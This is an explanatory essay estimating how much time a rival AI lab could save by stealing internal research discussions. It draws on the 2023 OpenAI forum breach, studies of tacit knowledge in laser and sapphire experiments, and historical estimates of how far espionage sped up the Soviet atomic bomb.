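# How Much a Rival Gains from Stolen AI Research Discussions

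## The OpenAI forum breach and the question it raises

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep much of their technical work secret. The most obvious target for theft is the finished AI model, because anyone who copies it can run it. A thief can also take the research behind the model, such as design documents, experimental results, and messages in which staff debate what works. Stolen discussions do not give a rival a working AI system, but they may let it build one sooner. Informed people disagree widely about how much sooner.

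In early 2023, a hacker got into the internal messaging systems of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and stole details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not get into the systems where the company builds and stores its AI.

### What is public about the breach

The New York Times broke the story on 4 July 2024, more than a year after the breach. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted the article as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). Two people familiar with the incident told the Times anonymously that OpenAI's executives had disclosed it to employees at an all-hands meeting in April 2023. They said the executives had also informed the board of directors, though the article gives no separate date for this.

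They decided against a public announcement because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They also believed, for reasons the article does not give, that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They therefore did not consider the incident a threat to national security, and they did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. That decision probably also limited what the public knows about the breach, because a criminal case might have produced court filings that described the stolen material. Outsiders have only a newspaper's summary.

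Later coverage added little to the Times report. Reuters, in a story that NDTV carried, and Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, mostly retold it. In Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*, an OpenAI spokesperson confirms the breach, stating that the company "identified and fixed the underlying security issue" and had told its board and employees the year before. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, quotes an almost identical email. Neither statement describes what the hacker read. According to a photo caption in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), another reprint of the Times article, the hacker saw conversations between researchers and other staff, but none of the code that OpenAI's systems run on.

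The Times linked the breach to Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI employee who warned the board in a memo that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI replied that it had dealt with the incident, and told the board, before Aschenbrenner joined. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he wrote the memo first, and that a "major security incident" a few weeks later prompted him to share it with board members. He had joined OpenAI as part of its superalignment team, a group working on the control of future AI systems, which the company announced in July 2023, three months after the all-hands meeting. He was therefore probably referring to a different incident, which he did not describe in the interview.

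The timing of the forum breach suggests what might have been at stake. *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 essay by Buck and Anders for the AI safety group Redwood Research, puts the end of GPT-4's main training run about seven months before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. In early 2023, OpenAI's staff therefore knew a good deal about a model that outsiders had not yet seen or had only just seen. It is not publicly known whether they discussed its design on the forum, or in what detail.

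Nothing public shows what any rival gained. None of the 2024 reports mentions the material being sold, leaked online, or used by a company. If the hacker really was a private individual, the discussions could have helped a competitor only if someone passed them on, which may never have happened.

Concern about espionage has persisted since the breach. In November 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) described how OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting former intelligence staff to defend against foreign spies.

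### What an AI lab holds

A thief who gets into an AI lab could go after several different things, and they help a rival in different ways.

- Model weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Whoever holds the file can run the model, given suitable computers.
- Code includes the programs that prepare data, train models and deliver them to users. A single custom training system can run to tens of thousands of lines.
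- Training data is the material from which a model learns. An article that OODA Loop excerpted in July 2024 makes the point that these collections are more than piles of scraped web pages, because people spend huge numbers of hours shaping them.
- Written discussions and designs include chat messages, design documents, experiment reports and plans. The OpenAI hacker took material of this sort.
- Staff know what the documents contain, and they also have tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that nobody has written down. They can take both to another employer.
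- Computing power, or compute, comes from specialised chips, along with the buildings and electricity that they need. A hacker may be able to misuse a lab's chips for a while but cannot copy them.

The written discussions are worth stealing for their algorithmic insights, which are techniques, methods or design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 such insights together halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months.

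The same insight can appear in several places on the list. A recipe for training a model can exist in code, in internal documentation and in the heads of the people who developed it. A rival might therefore get the same recipe from a hacked forum, a copied code archive or a new recruit, which makes it hard to attribute any later progress to one leak.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also contrast stolen weights, which give a thief a capability at once and without further research, with stolen insights, which provide no capability by themselves but can be applied to one generation of models after another. Applying an insight takes compute, data and engineers. A rival with none of these could have read or sold a copy of OpenAI's forum, but could not have used it to develop models.

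### Time saved

In June 2024 the Times asked Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, how dangerous it would be if someone stole the designs of her company's latest technology. She thought the theft would probably not be hugely harmful to society. Asked whether it could speed up a bad actor later on, she answered, "Maybe. It is really speculative." A more definite answer first requires a definition of "speed up".

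The useful measure of a rival's gain is how much sooner it reaches a capability than it would have without the theft. If a company would have had a model as good as GPT-4 in December, but stolen notes let it have one in September, the theft saved it three months. The time saved depends on the rival and the capability, so the same notes might save a close competitor several weeks and a beginner nothing.

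The first of the two dates is hard to establish because, once a theft has happened, nobody can observe it. It has to be estimated from what the rival would have done without the theft. Its engineers would still have run their own experiments, read published papers, hired people from other labs and studied competitors' products. Some of what they needed was openly available. Meta, for example, was openly sharing its AI designs at the time of the Times report. All of this brings the no-theft date forward and so reduces the time that a theft can save.

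The size of a theft, in pages or gigabytes, is a poor measure of how much a rival gains. Suppose a rival is waiting for a delivery of chips, on which it will train a model for thirteen weeks. A thief brings it 40,000 pages of another lab's messages, nearly all about a clever way of cleaning training data. The rival's own engineers would have finished an equally good method before the chips arrived, so the stolen pages don't make training start or end any sooner.

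Now suppose the thief instead brings a single sentence warning that training breaks down after six weeks with the settings the rival plans to use. The rival can correct the settings before it starts and finish at the end of week 13. Without the warning, it would have trained for six weeks, watched the run fail, corrected the settings and started again, finishing six weeks later, at the end of week 19.

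The value of that sentence also depends on what other labs publish and when the thief delivers it. Suppose another lab publishes a paper about the same fault at the end of week three. Without the stolen sentence, the rival would stop and restart then, and finish at the end of week 16, so the sentence saves three weeks. If the thief delivers it in week seven, after the run has failed, it saves no time.

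Real insights can be almost as short. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts who said the central idea of the transformer, the 2017 design behind most of today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The study finds no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal.

Time saved can also be negative. Research forums contain many ideas that later turn out to be wrong, and a rival could lose two months pursuing one. A theft may also save money without saving time, for instance if it spares the rival some expensive experiments but chip delivery dates still limit how fast it can progress.

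Neither date is available for the OpenAI breach, because no one has publicly identified a rival that received the material. Any estimate has to come from other cases and indirect evidence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways insights can leak, but do not estimate what the theft of any particular insight would be worth.

### A single theft and continuing access

A rival benefits differently from a hacker who copies a forum once than from a spy who reads it every week, even if both start with the same pages.

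A single theft gives the rival only what the lab had written down by then. The notes cannot help the rival before it steals them, which limits how much time they can save. If the rival would have reached some capability on its own nine months after the break-in, the theft cannot save it more than nine months. In practice it will save less, since the rival still has to understand the notes, test them and train a model. The notes also become outdated, because they don't show that the lab dropped a method a month later or which experiment finally worked.

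Continuing access, through an undetected intruder or a cooperative employee, removes that last weakness. The rival sees corrections as the lab makes them and learns of new projects when they begin. An employee can also answer questions. One example is o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering. According to Buck and Anders, the work behind it existed by November 2023 at the latest, and OpenAI kept it secret for about ten months, until the release in September 2024. A copy of the forum from early 2023 could have contained at most the beginnings of that work. Someone still reading OpenAI's messages that November might have had most of a year's warning.

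A single theft can still matter for a long time if the stolen insight stays valuable for long before others find it or something better replaces it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it to give better ones. They argue that a rival that had stolen the core techniques before publication could have improved every later generation of its models. That is true, but researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published the basic method in 2017, and every competitor could then use it freely. The thief's remaining advantage would have been its earlier experience with the method.

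The public accounts fit a single theft better than continuing access. They describe one hacker who took details from discussions, and OpenAI says it fixed the underlying problem. But no one has disclosed how long the hacker had access, and reading the discussions for a few months would have been more valuable than copying them in one night.

How much such a theft could be worth depends on how many valuable secrets AI labs have and how long they keep them, and opinions differ on this. Aschenbrenner's memo listed "key algorithmic secrets" with model weights among the things to keep from foreign governments, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider certain insights more strategically valuable, in some respects, than any single model. But a Google memo that leaked in May 2023, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, called keeping the company's technology secret "a tenuous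 proposition" because its researchers kept leaving for competitors. Buck and Anders doubt that AI companies have "that much secret sauce" even now.

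## What written records of research leave out

A thief who copies every message on a research forum still misses what the researchers know but never wrote down. Studies of how scientists learn one another's techniques give some idea of how much this is and what a newcomer must do to make up for it.

### Polanyi and the limits of telling

In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) observed that there are "things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist can keep a bicycle upright with no idea, or the wrong idea, of how it is done. Polanyi argued that skilled people attend to the whole performance and merely rely on the small movements that make it up, and that the performance fails if they switch their full attention to those movements.

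He thought intellectual skills work the same way. A medical student can read about the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but has to learn to recognise them at the bedside. One of his examples was Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice, and recognised him only in a film of him walking about.

Polanyi accepted that such knowledge can be partly put into words. Motion studies, for example, can identify some of the muscle movements in a skill, and he agreed that this may help in training. But he claimed that instructions always leave a gap, which learners have to close by their own intelligent effort. When they succeed, they discover something the teacher was unable to tell them.

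Polanyi also had a political purpose. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis traces the idea of tacit knowledge to Polanyi's fear that states were destroying the freedom of science. Nazi Germany and Stalin's Russia were the worst cases, but prominent British scientists also wanted the state to plan research. If the knowledge that research depends on is personal, the state cannot take it over, and only practising scientists can manage the work.

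In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) compared scientists to people assembling a jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another, each responding to the latest piece another has fitted. He argued that a central authority that tried to direct them would nearly halt progress. He also wrote that the methods of science cannot be fully spelled out, so they pass from master to apprentice as an art does.

The same reasoning suggests that a thief cannot acquire a laboratory's knowledge either. But the scientists in Polanyi's puzzle follow one another's work by reading published results. Polanyi thought text was very useful to people who had already served an apprenticeship, and a rival AI company employs many such people.

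### The laser builders

In the late 1960s, many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by running them at higher pressure. But an electric current tends to jump through dense gas in a single arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this in 1968 by sending very short pulses across the laser instead of along it. It kept the design secret for two years and announced it in early 1970 as the TEA laser, short for "transversely excited atmospheric". The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

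*The TEA Set*, by the sociologist Harry Collins (1974), traced how the ability to build this laser reached Britain. In the summer of 1971, Collins found two government and five university laboratories in Britain that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members in depth, and later did the same at the five North American laboratories that the technique had come from.

The British groups had plenty of written information about the laser. Most first heard of it from a short item in *New Scientist*, and a more detailed journal article followed in June 1970. About thirteen papers citing that article then appeared each quarter. Some groups also had unpublished drafts and internal reports. Several groups tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but nobody Collins spoke to had managed it. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that what you publish is "never enough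 to enable anyone else to do it".

The groups that succeeded had learned from a laboratory with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. In four of the twelve transfers Collins mapped, someone had worked for a longer period alongside the people they were learning from. Middlemen did not help unless they had built a laser themselves. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made a laser work.

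In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins later gave an example of what a visit added. The laser needed a big, heavy capacitor. A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect but not how far apart to put them, so builders who had only the diagram naturally stood the capacitor on the bench. This made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Those who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

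Contact did not always help, because the people with working lasers did not fully understand them. One laboratory passed on the equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A group that tried to do so could not overcome the difficulties. Meanwhile, another British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that the groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

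Some laboratories also kept secrets politely. They let visitors look around and answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who did not know what to ask could leave without learning the essential point.

Some of the missing knowledge could clearly have been written down. The right length for a wire takes only one line to record, as does the advice that rough electrodes will do. Telephone calls also helped several groups, even though a call carries only words. Unlike readers of articles, the callers had someone who could answer questions as they came up.

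### The sapphire measurement

Collins's second study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), is about a measurement. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University led by Vladimir Braginsky had reported that sapphire has an extremely high quality factor, or Q, which describes how slowly a material's vibrations die away after something sets it ringing. The group reported values of up to 400 million at room temperature. Physicists cared because the next generation of gravitational-wave detectors needed mirrors with a very high Q. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the result, but none got above about 50 million until the summer of 1999.

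To measure the Q of sapphire, the experimenter hangs a small cylinder of it in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating, and uses a laser to record how the vibration fades. Any energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the Q look lower than it is.

Western groups had a book by Braginsky and two colleagues, available in English since 1985. It described the clamping and the importance of a film of fat, such as pork fat, between thread and crystal. It even had a diagram of a crystal hanging from a very short thread, but a reader could easily assume the thread was drawn short for convenience.

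In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group tried 20 different suspensions on it over three weeks without getting above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had said. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another piece. After 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, the group measured a Q of over 100 million, the first such result in the West. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

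By watching Checkhov, the Glasgow group learned several things that they could have read, had anyone thought to write them down:

- They had been pumping air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before each run. Checkhov took half as long, because a poorer vacuum was good enough for everything but the final measurement.
- He kept the thread as short as possible, which made it less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy.
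- He used a fine Chinese silk thread, where they had used steel piano wire.

Greasing the thread was harder to put into words. Too much grease let the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. One experimenter judged the amount by the band the thread left on the crystal. Checkhov sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group copied the ear method and found that it worked only with some people's skin, so their notebook recorded whose grease was on each thread.

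The leader of the Glasgow group thought the most important lesson was patience. His team used to accept a value after a morning of similar results, whereas Checkhov would make tiny adjustments for days. Such persistence makes sense only for someone who believes a better result exists. The week in Moscow had convinced the Glasgow group that the Russians were careful and honest, so the group kept trying through months of failure. Other Western scientists suspected that the Russians' measurements were wrong, or that the Russians had special crystals.

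### From golden hands to a machine

Dennis describes a similar pattern in the spread of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator that Ernest Lawrence invented at Berkeley. Lawrence's group published many papers about it, but builders elsewhere often could not get theirs to work without one of his students. Even Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, brought in a Berkeley graduate when he decided to build a cyclotron in Washington. Today a company can buy a particle accelerator.

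The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which makes many copies of a stretch of DNA, changed in the same way. Dennis writes that each laboratory at first depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make the reaction work. Manufacturers later built the procedure into a standard machine, so users now need training only on the machine.

Knowledge that is tacit in one decade may therefore be explicit, or unnecessary, in the next. In the sapphire paper, Collins describes several ways this happens. Researchers talk to one another until the tricks are common knowledge, or they come to understand why a habit matters and can then explain it. Sometimes the skill spreads from person to person while remaining tacit, and sometimes a manufacturer builds it into a device.

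Notes about a brand new technique are the most valuable to a thief, because nobody else has it, but they are also the hardest to use, because even the inventors do not yet know which details matter. The laser builders were in that position. Notes written a few years later would be much clearer, but by then competitors may well have a textbook or a commercial product that does the same job.

### Where a discussion forum fits

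Collins eventually sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds, which he summarises in a reply to reviewers, *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but have not, because they are keeping a secret or do not realise that someone else needs to be told.
- Somatic tacit knowledge sits in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Scientists may be able to describe it, but reading the description does not teach anyone to ride.
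- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but judging which loaves are good enough depends on standards that bakers and customers share. Collins sees no way at present of making such knowledge explicit.

The three kinds of knowledge usually occur together, and they feel the same to a learner because learning any of them means spending time with someone who has it. But Collins now thinks that much of the knowledge the laser builders lacked was relational, and stolen documents could in principle supply that kind.

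An internal discussion forum probably contains much more of this knowledge than a published paper. Researchers writing a paper have limited space, may not want to help competitors, and by convention make their work look effortless. When they write to colleagues, they have less reason to hide a failed experiment, a doubt about a result, or a setting that works although nobody knows why. They also ask one another questions, and the answers stay on record. If someone at the Canadian laboratory had asked on a forum where to put the capacitor, anyone who stole the forum could have read the reply.

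A forum can also reveal how difficult a result was to achieve. Collins proposed that scientists should report this in their papers. His made-up example is a result that first took 17 months and about 165 runs, and now takes about seven runs. Readers who knew that would not give up after 20 failures. Few papers include such figures, but someone with a year of dated messages could estimate them.

A visitor to the laboratory can ask follow-up questions and notice what nobody thought to mention, which someone reading a copied forum cannot do. Colleagues on a forum also write for people who share their equipment, abbreviations and habits, so they leave out a lot that a paper would have to explain. In that respect, a forum may be harder for an outsider to use than a paper.

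Written records also leave out details that nobody noticed. Some early builders made the capacitor wire short because they were copying a laser with a short wire, without knowing that the length mattered. Someone who copies a working object reproduces such details without having to know about them, and the same should be true of someone who copies a working program. The OpenAI hacker reportedly saw conversations but no code, and so would have missed any choices that the staff had made without thinking about them.

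The management scholar Tsoukas objects to the popular view that tacit knowledge can simply be converted into explicit knowledge, but he accepts that people can discuss their skilled work. A forum is full of such discussion. An experienced reader can learn from it where to look and what to worry about, but reading it won't make an inexperienced person skilled.

### Does the concept explain failure or only name it?

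Saying that a group failed to copy something because it lacked tacit knowledge explains nothing unless there is some independent way to tell whether it lacked that knowledge. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, makes a related point about Collins's own example of builders who used a short wire. They had copied a feature of a machine, and Thornton doubts that this counts as knowledge if they did not know that the wire's length mattered.

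Thornton seems right about the word. But if a rival has a stolen circuit diagram and its laser still fails, it makes little difference to the rival whether it lacked knowledge or luck. The concept also leads to a testable prediction, that people who fail with documents will succeed after spending time with someone who has the skill. Both of Collins's studies broadly support this.

These cases are not clean tests, however. By the time the Glasgow group succeeded, it had an extra year of practice and a better piece of sapphire, so contact with Checkhov does not fully explain its success. In the laser study, no laboratory reported an outright refusal when it asked to visit another. With help available, groups had little reason to persist with documents alone, so their failures are weaker evidence of what a determined reader could do. Collins warned that he had picked a field unusually well suited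 to his argument, because it was new and experimental. He also said he could not rule out someone building the laser from published sources.

A bigger problem with applying the laser study to espionage is that the early articles were poor instructions partly because their authors wanted credit for the invention without giving it away. The readers' failure therefore reflects secrecy as well as tacit knowledge, and the study does not separate the two. *At the margins of tacit knowledge* (Lynch, 2013) argues that Collins underrates the interest of secrets and other relational knowledge, which show how blurred the line between tacit and explicit is. The distinction may be marginal in philosophy, but it greatly affects what a thief gains. Stealing the Canadians' notes would have helped the British groups much more if the Canadians had held back details than if they did not know why their own laser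 worked. Some groups had internal reports, which suggests that more documents would not have been enough, but Collins does not say how candid those reports were.

In *Taking the collective out of tacit knowledge*, Turner (2013) disputes Collins's category of collective tacit knowledge, arguing that the evidence for it shows only that people learn by interacting with one another, not that a group holds knowledge of its own. On Turner's view, an outsider might pick up what it needs from any sufficiently skilled colleagues, without joining the particular group that made the discovery.

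### Text and practice without contact

People sometimes manage without a teacher. In a brief report in July 1999, an Australian group said it had independently repeated the Russian sapphire result, using tungsten wire, and an American group measured high Qs in glass by an entirely different method. Collins also mentions that a British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version of the TEA laser.

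Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, describes how Iranian engineers filled a gap in their instructions for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The engineers had plenty of information about how to build the machines, but many of them went out of balance and destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually worked out that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, and that traces of sweat were enough to unbalance a rotor. Gloves solved the problem, but by then the engineers had lost a number of centrifuges and, Carrigan estimates, probably weeks of work to trial and error.

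More detailed text can also narrow the gap. By 1974 one journal had published unusually full instructions for a TEA laser, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university group that set out to follow them first telephoned the authors to check that the stated tolerances were correct. After the call, the group decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. When Collins described the case, he did not yet know whether the laser would work.

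A lack of tacit knowledge slows a project but doesn't stop it, which is why Dennis calls it a "show slower". The delay varies enormously. The Iranians probably lost weeks and the group with the over-precise electrodes perhaps six months, while the West took about 20 years to match the sapphire result. Missing skill explains only part of those 20 years, since the Cold War kept the scientists apart and some in the West did not believe the Russian numbers. A single missing detail may cause little delay if failures are quick and cheap and their cause is easy to find. In the sapphire experiments the cause was hard to find, because a badly greased thread and a poor crystal gave the same low reading.

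## How much time espionage saved the Soviet atomic bomb project

The Soviet physicists who built an atomic bomb in the 1940s had thousands of pages of secret American and British documents but, unlike the British laser builders, could not visit the people whose work they were copying. This put them in much the same position as a rival that has stolen the contents of a research forum. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own 49 months later, in August 1949. Historians and officials still disagree about how much longer the Soviets would have needed without their spies.

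### What the spies took and what the Americans published

Soviet intelligence on the bomb came first from Britain, where a committee of physicists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Moscow had the committee's findings, the MAUD report, almost as soon as the Americans did, according to *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), a discussion of a book by the historian Michael Gordin. The Soviets' source was John Cairncross, secretary to a member of the British cabinet.

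The two most important spies worked at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb. Klaus Fuchs was a German communist who had fled to Britain and went to Los Alamos with the British team. He was working at Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory when he confessed in January 1950. Ted Hall, the youngest physicist on the project, was 19 when he offered to help a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. American codebreakers later identified both men, but the government could not use the decoded messages in court, so it did not prosecute Hall.

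The essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes what other spies supplied. Russell McNutt passed on designs of the Oak Ridge uranium enrichment plant. Alan Nunn May sent data on a Canadian reactor and a tiny sample of uranium. Fewer than one in a thousand Manhattan Project employees spied for the Soviet Union, but together they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. The list of spies may still be incomplete. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reported the discovery of another, Oscar Seborer, over 70 years after he passed on his information.

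Some of the stolen pages described the bomb itself. Others described the plants that made its fuel, which had taken most of the project's effort, or recorded measurements of, for example, how plutonium behaves. In a 2010 talk to the Carnegie Council, Gordin said only about 1,000 of the pages were very pertinent.

The Americans also disclosed a good deal themselves. Within a week of the bombing of Hiroshima, the government published the Smyth Report, an official history of the project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, worried about what journalists and former employees might leak without an official account. According to Gordin, the rule was to publish nothing that a well-equipped laboratory could not work out within one to two years. Even under that rule, the report could save readers work that might have taken them 18 months.

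The Smyth Report showed Soviet readers how large the effort had to be and which problems they would have to solve. They could also guess from its omissions which approaches had failed. Soviet officials translated it and distributed it widely, and it became a primer for thousands of engineers and workers. The historian Barton Bernstein thinks it is still unclear how much the report sped up the Soviet bomb.

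The Soviets would have had the Smyth Report and the news from Hiroshima without any spies, so neither counts towards the time espionage saved. Until about 1943, the Americans were not sure a bomb was possible, but after August 1945 everyone knew it was.

### How the stolen material reached the scientists

The MAUD report had no effect for about a year. When it reached Moscow in the autumn of 1941, the German army was advancing on the city, and Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the enemy was trying to trick the Soviet Union into wasting resources on a hopeless project. Stalin ordered a small research project only in September 1942. David Holloway, who wrote the leading history of the Soviet bomb, estimates in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that the project still involved no more than about 1,000 people in early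 1945. Stalin made it a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, which did more to persuade him than years of secret reports had.

The physicist Igor Kurchatov, who led the project, first saw the intelligence in autumn 1942. He reported that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought, and that very good physicists had clearly written the British report. In a letter that appears in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), he told a party official that espionage had let his team "bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem", though saving labour does not always save time.

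Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where the information came from, so he proposed promising lines of research and suggested ideas in meetings and seminars, and the other physicists did the research themselves. They came to admire his scientific intuition, and many believed that another secret group was working on the same problems. According to Gordin, only the heads of large laboratories and their deputies could read the documents, and they had to sign a promise not to spread what they had read. Most of the physicists first learned in the late 1980s how much their country had stolen, and they were shocked.

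This secrecy must have wasted some of the intelligence, because people who could have used it never saw it. But it also meant that when a physicist who knew nothing of the American work reached the same answer as the Americans, Kurchatov had good reason to trust both results.

Soviet scientists had to do a lot of checking before they could use the stolen papers. The papers were in English, often out of date, and incomplete, because spies had taken whatever they could get. Beria set up parallel laboratories to test the information repeatedly, and kept a group of German scientists working separately in case the main effort failed. Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, according to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books. Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, and his colleagues still had to check everything themselves.

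Fuchs and Hall had both passed on the plutonium design, which helped because a mistake or a deliberate deception was much less likely to appear in both accounts. This reassured Soviet scientists who had reason to think they would be executed if the first test failed.

Historians differ on how complete the stolen design was. Gordin told the Carnegie Council that Fuchs and Hall conveyed only a basic idea and the Soviets had to work out the rest. Holloway calls Fuchs's description "rather detailed", and Carnegie Quarterly mentions a sketch with important dimensions. Holloway's version is more convincing, because Khariton told The Independent, "We had a copy of their bomb." His team had been working on its own design, but put it aside to build one that the Americans had already tested.

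### The estimates side by side

Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave an early public estimate in November 1950, ten months after Fuchs confessed. The Wanganui Chronicle, a New Zealand newspaper, reported it in *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950). Two later estimates come from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and from *Catching Fuchs*, a book review in History Today by Rodric Braithwaite, a former British ambassador to Moscow. Both are repeated from elsewhere without naming their source. The table lists these estimates alongside the views of Holloway and Gordin.

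| Estimate | Time saved | Whose information | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, in the Wanganui Chronicle | One to two years | Fuchs's | An official's judgement |
| Holloway, in Carnegie Quarterly | About two to three years | All intelligence on the American bomb | A judgement, informed by a detailed history of the project |
| FAS | About two years | All the spies' | "Some estimates" |
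| History Today | Six months to two years | Fuchs's | "One recent estimate" |
| Gordin, in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* | Possibly none | All the spies' | A reconstruction of how the Soviets checked and adapted the material |

Dean said that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb, and that Fuchs "knew all about it". That is good reason to think Fuchs had a lot to give away, but it does not show how long the Soviets would have needed without him. Dean was poorly placed to know that, since the West had no spies inside the Soviet Union in those years. He was also speaking at a time of great alarm. Time's *Spies* quotes a congressional committee as saying that Fuchs had done more damage than any other spy "in the history of nations". Many Americans could not believe that Soviet industry had built a bomb so quickly by itself, so they were tempted to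 credit the spies.

Holloway wrote that "the best estimates" pointed to a Soviet bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence. He reasoned that the Soviet Union had strong schools of physics and radiochemistry and competent engineers, and that by 1941 its physicists had made considerable progress in working out the conditions for an explosive chain reaction. People usually round the time saved to two or three years, but a date in 1951 or 1952 would be anywhere from 16 to 40 months after the actual test. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* calls the figure a subjective guess, though a believable one from the person who had studied the project most thoroughly.

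In his 2009 book *Red Cloud at Dawn*, Gordin argued that the Soviets put so much work into checking and adapting the stolen data that it is an open question whether they saved any time. The essay replies that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, which seems generally right. Gordin's position is also milder than the table suggests. He told the Carnegie Council that the Soviets would probably have built the bomb "in not much longer" without spies, which implies some saving. In his reply to Schweber and colleagues, he says he avoids speculating about how events might have turned out differently. He seems to doubt that anyone can put a number on the saving, rather than estimating it at zero.

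The estimates also measure different things. Dean's figure and the one in History Today are for Fuchs alone. Without Fuchs, the Soviets would still have had Hall's account of the plutonium design, so losing him would have delayed them less than losing the whole network. An estimate that Fuchs saved them one year is therefore compatible with an estimate that all the spies together saved them two.

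Russians have argued about credit as well as dates. In the 1990s, some former intelligence officers said that the Soviet success was due to their information. Khariton and Smirnov, in *The Khariton version* (1993), rejected the claim that spies rather than physicists were responsible for the bomb. Each side had its own reputation to defend, so a senior official of the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service gave the scientists' case more weight when he sided with them. The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB* reports that he credited physicists with most of the work, while the service admitted that the physicists had used stolen information.

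Western forecasts from before the Soviet test offer another way to estimate when the Soviets would have built a bomb without espionage, because the forecasts did not explicitly allow for spying. Gordin collects many of them in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. In 1946, the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote that another country could have a bomb in five years, or by about 1951. In September 1948, the CIA thought the most probable date was mid-1953 and the earliest possible was mid-1950. Taken at face value, these forecasts suggest that espionage saved between one and four years.

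But a forecast can be wrong for reasons other than espionage. Groves predicted in late 1945 that the Soviets would probably need about 20 years. They took about four, and nobody thinks that spies saved them the other 16. According to Gordin, Groves correctly identified the obstacles but underestimated Stalin, who could force an entire economy to work on the bomb however much his people suffered. The gap between the forecast and the actual date includes that mistake along with any effect of espionage.

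### Waiting for uranium and plutonium

A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which reactors make from uranium. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where its uranium would come from. Groves had quietly bought up 97% of the world's known supply, most of it from the Belgian Congo. Gordin calls uranium the bottleneck of the Soviet project, and says that the uranium shortage, run-down heavy industry and competing civilian needs slowed the project most.

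The Soviets took uranium wherever they could find it. During the war Kurchatov had even asked the United States for 16 tons of uranium compounds through its aid programme for allies. Ethan Pollock, another historian who wrote with Schweber, writes that this put Groves in a dilemma, because sending the uranium might help the Soviets build a bomb and refusing might reveal that the Americans were building one. Groves sent about half a ton, which Kurchatov used in his experiments.

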